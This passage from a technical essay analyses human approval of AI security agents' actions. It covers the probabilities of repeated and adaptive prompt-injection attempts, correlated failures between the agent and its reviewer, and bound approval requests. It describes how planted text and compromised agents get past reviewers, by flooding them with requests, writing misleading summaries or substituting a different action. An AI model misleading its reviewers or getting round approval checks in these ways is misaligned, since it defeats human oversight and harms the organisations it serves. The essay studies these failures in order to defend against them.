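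The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who approves everything. In that case *h* = 1, so the organisation has only the agent's check, and the human approval just adds delay.

### Repeated tries

The chance that a try fails is 1 − *a*·*h*. If the tries are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success within *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *a*·*h*)^*n*

Against the agent alone, an attacker with *a* = 0.3 has a 51% chance of succeeding within two tries. With the reviewer added, the attacker needs about 23 tries to reach 50%, and 76 to reach 90%. Since a web request costs almost nothing to send, 76 tries would not deter many attackers. However, about 7 of the first 23 tries would get past the agent to the reviewer, who would probably refuse most of them.

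Real attempts are not fully independent. Anthropic's system card describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 27 of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but the successes were concentrated in only 13. When successes cluster like this, the formula overstates how much an attacker gains by persisting against one target.

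That automated attacker had trained on older models and did not adjust to Opus 5. An attacker who learns from each failure does better. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected hidden instructions planted on real websites and replayed them against browser agents. The replayed instructions succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then let a program revise each failed instruction based on the agent's response, for up to 64 tries, and success rose to between 30.66 and 95.41%. If every try had the same chance of success as the replays, 64 tries would have succeeded on about 27 to 93% of tasks, so an attacker who adapts can perhaps do about as well as the formula predicts. The comparison is rough, because the agents with the lowest and highest rates may not be the same in both tests.

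The program that revised the attacks could see what the agent had done and why each attempt had failed. An intruder who plants text in a log rarely has that information, which is another reason to keep the agent's verdicts private.

### Reporting refusals

The repetition formula does not account for any consequence of a refusal beyond the failed try. A reviewer who finds a request suspicious can report it, and the security team may then block the attacker or remove the planted text. Anthropic notes about its own tests that repeated attempts against a real target increase the risk of detection.

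Suppose that each refusal by the reviewer leads to a report that ends the attack with chance *d*. When a request reaches the reviewer, the attack succeeds with chance *h* and ends in a report with chance (1 − *h*)·*d*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. A patient attacker keeps going until one of these two endings occurs, so the chance of eventual success is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)·*d*)

With *h* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, the attacker's eventual chance of success is 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. Without reports it would be 100%, because an attacker who kept trying would eventually get through. Even infrequent reports make a large difference. If only one refusal in ten ended the attack, the chance would fall to 53%. If every refusal did, it would be 10%, the same as for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

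The agent's error rate, *a*, does not appear in this formula. An agent that is harder to fool makes a patient attacker wait longer for each chance at the reviewer, but it doesn't change what happens once a request gets there. The agent affects the final odds only if its own refusals can also end the attack. Let that chance be *r*. The attacker's eventual chance of success becomes

*a*·*h* / (*a*·*h* + *a*·(1 − *h*)·*d* + (1 − *a*)·*r*)

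With *r* = 0.2, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding falls from about 18% to about 10%. Making the agent half as easy to fool would now lower it to about 6%. If the attacker controls the agent, the chance returns to about 18%, because a compromised agent never refuses the attacker's requests.

An organisation should therefore treat a refusal as possible evidence of an attack. Reviewers need a quick way to report a suspicious request to someone who can investigate. Both *d* and *r* depend on what happens after the refusal. If reviewers report 80% of the bad requests they refuse and the security team stops the attack in half of the reported cases, *d* is 0.4. Software can also compare refusals, so that the team notices when five different alerts contain similar planted text.

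An agent's refusals can easily go unnoticed. When an agent refuses to close a real alert, the alert stays open and someone should investigate it. But when it ignores a planted instruction to disable an account, it may make no request at all, and nobody learns that an attacker tried. The agent should flag planted instructions even when they don't affect its decision, because a failed attempt is still good evidence of an attacker.

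Reports protect the organisation that makes them more than they discourage attackers in general. If an attacker can move to another company at no cost after being caught, the expected cost per success is still 1,333, because each try costs the same and works equally often. The attacker's costs rise only if detection takes away something valuable, such as a hijacked account. At *h* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, an attacker loses 4.5 campaigns per success. If each loss costs 500, the expected cost per success rises by 2,250, which is more than the two checks alone cost the attacker.

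### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

These formulas assume the reviewer is equally alert on every request. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent that can read emails, files and databases, send messages, run commands and change equipment settings. The tools and attacks ran as real code in a test environment, but this part of the study used mathematical assumptions for the agent's susceptibility and the reviewer's behavior.

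The simulated reviewer catches a bad request with chance

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L* is the average number of approval requests that an ordinary task generates, and *k* counts the attacker's earlier tries and the earlier requests in the same task. A fresh reviewer with no other work catches 90% of bad requests, which matches *h* = 0.1. After ten requests, the same reviewer catches about 44%. The study has no data from human reviewers to support these numbers.

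Aljumaily and colleagues tested this reviewer against a compromised agent that tried every attack in a library and flooded the reviewer with requests. Without a deterministic policy check, the attacker carried out a severe action in 100% of episodes, meaning one rated at least 8 on a ten-point scale of harm, such as running a system command or sending confidential data to an outsider.

Severe actions still occurred in 92.6% of episodes when the researchers switched off the effects of workload and repeated requests, so fatigue was not the main cause. The rate stayed high because even a constant chance of error adds up over many requests. By the repetition formula, a reviewer who always misses one bad request in ten has about a 93% chance of missing at least one of 25.

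The reviewer did better when the agent was not compromised. Against an attacker who adapted over up to 25 tries, review alone reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 64%.

### Limiting the number of requests

An approval budget is a limit on approval requests per task, after which the gate refuses further requests automatically. It puts a ceiling on *n* in the repetition formula. In the simulation, with fatigue switched back on and still no policy check, a compromised agent achieved the following:

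| Requests allowed per task | Episodes with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A budget of eight was almost useless, because the reviewer saw enough bad requests to miss one. Ordinary tasks needed only 0.6 approvals on average, so a budget of two rarely interfered with them. The best limit depends on how many approvals legitimate work needs, which an organisation can check in its own records.

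A budget also fails if the attacker can easily get a new one. If the limit applies per task and a compromised agent can start any number of tasks, the attacker can send one request from each. A SOC should therefore also count requests that concern the same account, server or alert, whichever task they come from.

Attackers may also try to use up the budget deliberately. This does little harm if the requests are to close alerts, because refused alerts stay open. It is more dangerous if the SOC needs approval to disable a hijacked account, because an attacker who exhausts the budget could keep the account active, so reaching the limit should alert someone who can deal with the case without going through the agent.

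Existing software often has no such limit. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that none of the seven agent systems in which flooding could be measured limited it within a run. In the paper's simulation, limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

A per-task limit does not protect a reviewer who handles requests from many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer by risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This would keep *L* low in Aljumaily and colleagues' formula, whereas an approval budget keeps *k* low.

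### Fixed rules before the reviewer

A deterministic policy check can refuse some requests before a human sees them. For example, fixed code can allow the agent to disable only the account named in the alert, and never an administrator's account. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves low-risk actions automatically, and sends the rest to a human. This reduces the reviewer's workload, and repeating a forbidden request gains the attacker nothing because the code refuses it every time.

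How well a policy check stops attacks depends heavily on its rules. Aljumaily and colleagues compared four checks using 33 attack variants that would have worked without a defence. The simplest check, a list of tools the agent could use, let through 27 variants. Basic checks on the details of each action, such as the recipient of an email, let through 18, and a more careful version let through 6. The strongest check let through only 1, by allowing only the specific actions that the user's task required and stopping confidential data from leaving.

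This part of the study has some support from real models. The researchers ran the same tasks with two small open models. With the strongest check in place, the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attack episodes, but the action went ahead in only 7.7%. However, the test favours the strongest check, because the researchers used the check's own list of permitted actions to decide whether an action was authorised. A real organisation would have to write its own list and would probably make mistakes. The researchers did not test any form of human review with the real models.

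The simulation tested the policy checks and human review together against a compromised agent. Reviewers saw severe actions and, once the agent had read outside material, most lesser actions too.

| Policy check | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review | Severe actions without review | Severe actions with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
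| List of permitted tools | 92% | 75% | 62% | 54% |
| Careful checks on details | 62% | 35% | 8% | 2% |
| Only actions the task requires | 23.1% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |

Review helped most when the policy check had already removed most of the attacks. The 23.1% that got past the strongest check corresponds to three of the 13 tasks. In these tasks, the attacker could do harm through an action the agent was allowed to take, such as writing a false statement in a report or putting a phishing link in an email. Fixed rules can't prevent a false report this way because they can only check whether the agent may write it, not whether it is true.

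Aljumaily and colleagues also tried sending the reviewer only the severe actions. When the strongest policy check ran first, this review added no protection, and attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of episodes. The policy check had already blocked every unauthorised severe action, so the only severe requests that reached the reviewer were legitimate. The remaining harmful actions had low severity ratings, 3 for writing a file and 5 for sending an email, so the gate approved them without review. The attack success rate fell to 8.7% only when the reviewer also saw actions rated 3 or higher that the agent requested after reading outside material.

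Closing an alert is a similar case. It would probably get a low severity rating, so review based only on severity would miss it, and a fixed rule cannot determine whether the alert describes a real attack. A log-reading agent also constantly reads outside material, so a rule that required review whenever it did so would send almost everything to the reviewer. The SOC would have to specify which decisions need review, such as closing a serious alert.

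Reviewing severe actions still helps when some rules are missing. When the researchers randomly removed a fifth of the strongest check's rules, average harm from a compromised agent rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on the ten-point scale. Severity-only review reduced this to 1.36, and the broader review reduced it to 0.80. With all the rules missing, average harm was 10 under either kind of review.

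## When do the agent and the reviewer fail together?

The chance that both the agent and the reviewer fail equals the product of their failure rates only if the two checks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose an intruder plants a false trip in the company's travel records to explain a login from abroad. The agent reads the records and treats the trip as real. The reviewer checks the agent's work against the same records and makes the same mistake.

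The size of the error depends on the covariance between an attack's chance of fooling the agent and its chance of fooling the reviewer. Covariance is positive if attacks that work well on the agent also tend to work well on the reviewer, negative if they tend to work badly on the reviewer, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

Let *a* be the agent's average chance of failure across all attacks, and *h* the reviewer's average across the same attacks, including those the agent would have stopped. The chance that an attack fools both is

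*a* × *h* + covariance

### Where the formula comes from

Software engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. They hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working apart is not enough. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write to the same specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programmers whose programs would get *x* wrong. The chance that two programs fail together follows in three steps:

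1. Pick two programs at random. On a particular input *x*, each fails with chance *θ*(*x*), so both fail with chance *θ*(*x*)².
2. Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of *θ*(*x*)² over all inputs.
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of spread. If one program fails with average chance *p*, both fail with chance *p*² plus the variance of *θ*.

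Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicated. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Two programs can fail together far more often than independence would imply. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs. The most common input makes up 99% of use and every program handles it correctly, so all failures fall in the remaining 1%. A single program fails 0.58% of the time on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. The second program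 still helps, but much less than the independent figure suggests.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input *x* may be hard for one method and easy for the other, so each method has its own difficulty, *θA*(*x*) and *θB*(*x*). The chance that both programs fail on *x* is *θA*(*x*) × *θB*(*x*). Averaged over all inputs, this equals the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of *θA* and *θB*. Unlike variance, covariance can be negative, so two programs that are different enough could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system.

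The same formula applies to the agent and the reviewer, with attacks in place of inputs. It assumes that in any given attack, the agent's mistake does not cause the reviewer's.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of attacks are ordinary, such as crude planted commands, and 10% are hard, such as a false story backed by a forged record.

| Attacks | Share | Fool the agent | Fool the reviewer | Fool both |
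|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 10% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 9.8% | 7.4% |

Overall, 7.4% of attacks fool both checks (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.72). Multiplying the average success rates gives only 1.8% (0.18 × 0.098). The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the covariance, and almost all of it comes from the hard attacks, which succeed much more often than average against both checks.

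Under the two-approval rule, the reviewer sees only requests that the agent has approved, and half of the attacks among them are hard ones. The reviewer therefore misses 41% of the attacks that get past the agent, but would miss only 9.8% of all attacks. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a general sample of attacks would badly overestimate how well they perform under this rule. It should test them on attacks that have already fooled the agent. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the reviewers' miss rate on those attacks gives the correct joint failure rate, 7.4%, without calculating the covariance.

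Improving the agent may also help less than expected. Suppose a new model stops every ordinary attack but is no better against the hard ones, so its failure rate halves from 18% to 9%. The attacker's chance of fooling both the agent and the reviewer falls only from 7.4% to 7.2%, because the reviewer would nearly always have caught the attacks that the new model stops. If the two checks were independent, that chance would have halved too.

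### When the attacker chooses the attack

The average success rate depends on the mix of attacks, which the attacker chooses. In the example, an attacker who uses only hard attacks succeeds 72% of the time. An organisation that had correctly measured the 7.4% average would underestimate this attacker's success rate by a factor of about ten.

The attacker's costs also fall. With the earlier costs of 10 to try the agent and 100 to try the reviewer, the expected cost per success would be 1,587 if the two failed independently. The true figure is 379 for the mix of attacks and 139 for hard attacks alone. If the forged record that fools the agent also fools the reviewer with no further work, the cost drops to 14, compared with 11 for fooling the agent alone, so the second approval adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost.

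Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probabilities apply even to deliberate attacks, because both sides face uncertainty. Attackers don't know all the system's weaknesses, and its owner doesn't know what attackers will try. An attacker may therefore need many attempts to find the hard attack. But the paper also notes that once intruders discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. Records from before the discovery can therefore make the system look much safer than it will be afterward.

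Against a determined attacker, the relevant measure is the success rate of the attack that most often gets past both the agent and the reviewer. An organisation can't list every possible attack, but it can test the main types separately and look for any that often fool both. For much the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing intrusion detectors (programs that look for signs of a break-in) by type of attack, and they complain that published tests often report only averages.

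### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile.

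Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, and they gave every program a different set so that the tests would not remove the same errors from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted 28th program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If failures were independent, these rates would imply that two or more programs failed together in only about 126 of the million cases, and three or more in less than one. In fact, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and three or more in 704. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

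The students had often misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but computer rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Students from different universities shared errors, and even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

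Using several programs still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three that decided by majority. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once per million. Reliability also varied a lot around these averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

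The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual development process and too little testing, and that more disciplined experiments at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates, and that none of the UCLA studies had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included Kelly, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

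The UCLA group emphasised that different programs rarely contained the same fault. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still cause failures on the same input, and that many of the faults they found were in unrelated parts of the programs. Similarly, under the two-approval rule, the agent could miss an intrusion because a planted note misled it, and the reviewer could miss the same intrusion because the login happened during a busy shift.

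Joseph argued that a group of programs fails completely only if most of them give similar wrong answers, because different wrong answers would reveal that something had gone wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. Even if Joseph was right about software, the argument doesn't apply here, because the agent and the reviewer can answer only yes or no. If both wrongly approve a request, their answers match and don't reveal the mistake.

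Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. Their numbers don't apply to an AI agent and a human, who differ far more than two students writing Pascal. The experiment also covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. But the experiment shows that keeping two checkers apart is not enough to make their failures independent.

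### Four sources of dependence

A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes several checks fail together. In a SOC, one such cause is that the agent and the reviewer rely on the same evidence. An intruder who controls a server can delete the records of a break-in before the server sends its logs to the log store. The gate then shows the reviewer exactly what the store contains, as designed, but the agent and the reviewer both see a log with nothing suspicious in it. Better judgement would help only if they noticed that records were missing or had another source, such as firewall records that the intruder doesn't control.

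The dependence is stronger if the reviewer's only source is the agent's summary, because the agent's mistake then causes the reviewer's. Suppose a planted note fools the agent half the time. When it does, the agent writes a false summary that convinces the reviewer 80% of the time. Otherwise, the agent writes an accurate summary and the reviewer is never fooled. The note therefore fools the reviewer 40% of the time overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a 20% chance that it fools both. The true figure is 40%, because the reviewer is fooled only when the agent is. The covariance formula also gives 20%, because with only one attack the failure rates can't vary across attacks. The danger is real, because planted text often spoiled the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

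Shared accounts and devices let an attacker provide both approvals without fooling anyone. If the agent runs under an administrator account that can also reset the reviewer's password, an intruder who steals that account can log in as the reviewer. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about backup servers. Breaking into all of them takes several times the work of breaking into one if each has its own strong password, but almost no extra work if they share a hidden flaw that lets an intruder in.

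Finally, the agent and the reviewer may miss the same attacks even if they share no evidence or equipment. In Cloudflare's tests, AI models often missed a few malicious lines hidden in library code. A person would probably miss them too, because few people can read several megabytes of code carefully. Both might also trust a familiar remote-support program that an intruder is misusing, or fail to recognise a new type of attack.

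### Several approvers and one false display

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. McGrath (2025) reported that it was the largest theft the industry had seen, and the FBI (2025) attributed it to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet, which releases funds only if enough authorised people sign. According to the security company Cyfrin, the wallet had six possible signers and required three signatures. If three signers each had an independent 10% chance of approving a bad transaction, the chance that all three would approve it would be one in a thousand.

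But the signers all used the same web interface, which the attackers had compromised. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the signers believed they were authorising routine transactions when they were approving a change to the wallet itself. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that every signer saw the falsified display, which showed the correct address, according to the crypto news site Blockworks. If the signers trusted the display, three signatures gave no more protection than one. Requiring all six signers would have helped only if at least one of them had checked the transaction outside that interface.

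Zhou, who signed last, checked the web address and the destination on the display, and both looked right. He later admitted that he "didn't check fully", so carelessness may have played a part as well as the display. A separate device that showed what the signers were really approving might have exposed the fraud if they had read its screen.

The signers were all people, but an AI agent that read the same display would have had the same false information. If the agent had instead read the transaction itself, through a system the attackers had not touched, it could have compared the transaction with an ordinary transfer and refused to approve it. The benefit would have come from the separate source of evidence, even if the agent's judgement was no better than Zhou's.

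### When human and machine weaknesses differ enough

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make a second check fail on different occasions from the first. Designers can separate the checks so that they share fewer causes of failure. They can also make the checks work differently and hope that their weaknesses differ. The most ambitious approach is to find out where one check is weak and choose another that is strong there. In a SOC, this would mean giving the reviewer the tools and training to catch the attacks that most often fool the agent.

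The best partner for the agent may therefore not be the reviewer with the lowest failure rate. In the worked example, the reviewer missed 9.8% of attacks on average but 80% of the hard ones. Suppose another reviewer ignores the written records, phones the employee, and misses 15% of attacks, whether hard or not. This reviewer misses more attacks on average, but only 2.7% of attacks would fool both the agent and the reviewer, instead of 7.4%. An attacker who used only hard attacks would succeed 13.5% of the time instead of 72%.

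Some attacks clearly affect machines and people differently. A person reading a phishing email would not see the hidden passages that Bertiger and Wescott described. The fake markers that misled Pandey and Bhujang's agent would probably look strange to an analyst reading the raw log. Threats work only on the human reviewer. Against such attacks, a human and an agent probably complement each other well, as long as the reviewer sees the original material.

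A plausible lie can fool both the agent and the reviewer. If prompt injection is becoming more like social engineering, as OpenAI argues, their weaknesses may become more alike as models improve. The agent would fail less often, but a larger share of its remaining failures would involve lies that also fool the reviewer.

A human reviewer adds protection when their weaknesses differ enough from the agent's that no single attack works well against both. The most dependable way to achieve this is for the reviewer to check a source the attacker has not reached, such as the employee or a separately protected record. A reviewer who reads the same evidence as the agent adds protection mainly against tricks aimed at machines.

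Direct measurements of how often the same attack fools both an AI agent and a human reviewer are hard to find, so an organisation would have to run its own tests. This is practical when failures are common. In 300 test attacks with the same mix as the worked example, about five would be expected to fool both if the two failed independently, but the true average would be about 22.

Measuring how often the agent and the reviewer fail together becomes impractical when joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for systems that almost never fail, and that nobody should simply assume it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than the earlier estimate of one joint failure in 5,000 attacks, an organisation would need to run about 15,000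 test attacks with no joint failures. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it had tested.

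## What must the reviewer be shown?

The reviewer needs to judge the action that the gate will carry out, using evidence that the agent has neither selected nor rewritten. A compromised agent that writes the request can describe one action while asking for another, and even a careful reviewer could then approve the wrong action.

Existing products don't always meet this requirement. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight agent systems, and in four of them the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved.

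Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, explain the weakness of ordinary approval prompts with a short formula. Their work concerns AI agents that operate a web browser. Let *θ* stand for the true details of an action, such as what it does, to whom and for how much. An ordinary prompt computes its description from two other things, the labels on the web page (*ℓ*) and the text the model writes (*m*):

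description = *f*(*ℓ*, *m*)

An attacker can influence both *ℓ* and *m*, and the formula does not include *θ*, so a harmful action can have a harmless description. In one of the paper's examples, a button labelled "Save draft" sends money. If the prompt repeats that label, the user sees a request to approve saving a draft.

Irshad and colleagues replace the formula with *g*(*θ*, *I*), where *I* is the user's own instruction. Fixed code reads the true details from the form the browser is about to submit and marks any recipient or amount the user never mentioned. In a SOC, the alert can serve as the instruction, provided that detection software created it and the agent can't edit it.

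### Tying the approval to one action

Banks face a similar problem when customers approve payments online. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a set of European payment rules, requires the provider to show the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

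A SOC's gate can apply the same idea to security actions in five steps:

1. The agent submits the action, the target and any settings as separate fields. It may add a reason, but the gate doesn't use the reason to build the request.
2. The gate puts the fields into a standard form, looks up the target in the company's own records, and adds a request number and an expiry time.
3. The gate calculates a hash of the whole request. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the request produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two requests with the same one.
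4. The gate displays the request on a screen that the agent cannot write to. If the reviewer approves, the reviewer's device signs the hash and the request number.
5. The gate marks the approval as used and carries out its own stored copy of the request. If the agent sends a changed version, the hashes don't match and the gate refuses.

In its catalogue of controls, NIST calls the connection in step 4 a trusted path. The control's text, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *SC 11*, specifies a physically or logically isolated connection between the user and the trusted parts of the system. The Bybit signers had no such connection, since they all relied on a web interface that the thieves had altered.

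The expiry time matters because circumstances change. An approval to disable an account at 3 a.m. shouldn't still work at noon, after the employee has recovered the account. The gate also has to mark the approval as used before it acts. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment could both go through. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that uses up the permission for one exact action before executing it.

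The request must also identify its target unambiguously. The European Banking Authority notes that the payment rules do not specify how to identify a payee, and gives an account number as one possibility. Kodathala and colleagues found a sample payment screen that displayed a name chosen by the merchant, although the system tied the approval to a separate identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the person paying. A reviewer at a company with two employees called J. Smith could likewise confuse their accounts. The gate should therefore show the account's unique number along with the person's name and job.

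Some agent software also lets the reviewer edit a request before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such products. The gate should treat the edited version as a new request, just as it should when the agent changes a request.

### One request in two forms

Suppose the finance account from the earlier example has logged in from abroad, and detection software has raised an alert. The intruder has planted text that leads the agent to propose disabling a different account, which belongs to the analyst on call. The reviewer first sees only the agent's summary:

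> Account compromised. Overnight login from abroad, followed by payroll downloads. Recommend disabling the account immediately to prevent further data loss. Confidence: high.

All of this is true of the finance account, but the summary leaves out which account the gate would disable. A reviewer who already knew about the alert would probably approve.

The bound request for the same action could look like this:

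| Field | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Disable account and end its sessions | Agent's proposal |
| Target | Account 20418, Dana Reyes, security analyst, on call tonight | Agent's proposal, with name and job from the staff directory |
| Account in the alert | 11873, finance. Does not match the target | Detection software |
| Target's logins, past 24 hours | 08:55 and 21:58, both from the office network | Login records |
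| Finance account's logins, past 24 hours | 09:10, office network; 03:02, foreign address not seen before | Login records |
| Finance account's downloads | 214 payroll files, 03:04 to 03:11 | File server records |
| Valid | Until 03:35, for one use | Gate |
| Agent's reason | The summary above, marked as unverified | Agent |

The reviewer can now see that the agent has named the wrong account, and can refuse the request and report it. The finance account still needs attention, so the reviewer should ask for a new request that names it.

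A fixed rule could also have blocked this request. The reviewer contributes more when the target is correct but it is unclear whether an intruder or the employee logged in, because the login and download records show what needs explaining.

### Who chooses the evidence

In the example, the gate fetched the records. If the agent had chosen them, it could have shown only the finance account's foreign login, which would have supported its false summary. An organisation can prevent this by listing the records that the reviewer must be shown for each type of request. The agent may add records to the list but not remove any.

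A reviewer who sees the original records can notice when a summary is wrong. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text led the agent to describe a log entry as routine traffic, although the entry contained an obvious attack on a database. A reviewer who saw the entry beside the summary would have had a good chance of spotting the contradiction.

Summaries can also mislead when no attacker is involved. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 18 analysts worked with 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a language model wrote without human help often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

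Banstola and colleagues spent about 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports, and other analysts used it during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, the analysts reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. The researchers attribute this mainly to how easily analysts could check the output. Whenever the assistant looked something up, separate software opened the same page and took a screenshot, so the analyst could see the original result.

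The high rate of reuse shows that analysts were willing to rely on the assistant, but it doesn't show that the assistant was right. The assistant couldn't reword the screenshots, but it still decided which lookups to make, so if it had been misled, it could have skipped the one that would have exposed an intruder.

Showing the reviewer everything the agent did also works poorly. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. Grouping the actions into summaries shortened the lists but could hide errors. A redesigned display made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. An organisation should therefore judge a display by whether reviewers refuse bad requests, not by whether they feel well informed.

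### What formal proofs can establish

Kodathala and colleagues built a gate called Agent Step-Up that follows the five steps above and uses the reviewer's phone as the separate screen. The phone signs each approved request with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the device, and the agent receives only a reference number. The screen lists every recipient or account in its title and makes hidden characters visible. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box labelled "untrusted".

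They then checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, however many sessions the attacker opens. The attacker in the model controls the agent completely. Kodathala and colleagues tested 53 statements about Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs, and each turned out true or false as they had predicted. For Agent Step-Up, the main results were:

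- an action runs only if the human has already approved that same action;
- one approval leads to at most one execution;
- an outsider can verify which request the phone signed.

The first result depends on three assumptions. The reviewer must decide from the trusted part of the screen rather than the agent's explanation. The attacker must not be able to register a phone in the reviewer's name. The page must display the same request that the phone signs, because the phone doesn't show what it is signing. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

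The proofs therefore show what the phone signed, but they can't show that the reviewer read or understood it. They also cover only the model of the design, so the roughly 5,600 lines of code that implement it could still contain mistakes.

### Test results without human reviewers

Kodathala and colleagues also ran 27,108 scripted trials, replayed 609 attacks from a public benchmark, and asked language models to act as approvers. No people took part. In the trials and replays, a program with assumed habits and error rates stood in for the human.

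Tying the approval to the action was the most reliable protection. Without this tie, the simulated attacker could always reuse an approval or substitute another action. Agent Step-Up stopped both every time. This protection works even if the reviewer is inattentive, because the gate compares the action with the approval.

How well a trusted display works depends much more on the reviewer. In the benchmark attacks, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. When the agent wrote the description, 54% of these attacks succeeded. With a screen written by the gate, 3% succeeded against a simulated reviewer who compared the request with the task, but 54% still succeeded against one who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Removing the explanation reduced that rate to 5%. A SOC could therefore hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer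 has examined the evidence and recorded a view.

Fifteen language models from nine companies judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests. They refused 30% of the harmful ones when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the gate's version. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, which did not mention the copy, and refused it when they saw the gate's version, which listed both recipients.

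The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the gate's version, but none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. In 88 of the 103, the models objected to placeholder text that the messages contained instead of real content. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The results are useful to companies that use a second model as an approver, but they don't show how often a SOC's human reviewers would notice the hidden copy.

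Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. However, the attacker in the tests could not tamper with that screen, and such tampering is the main danger a phone guards against.

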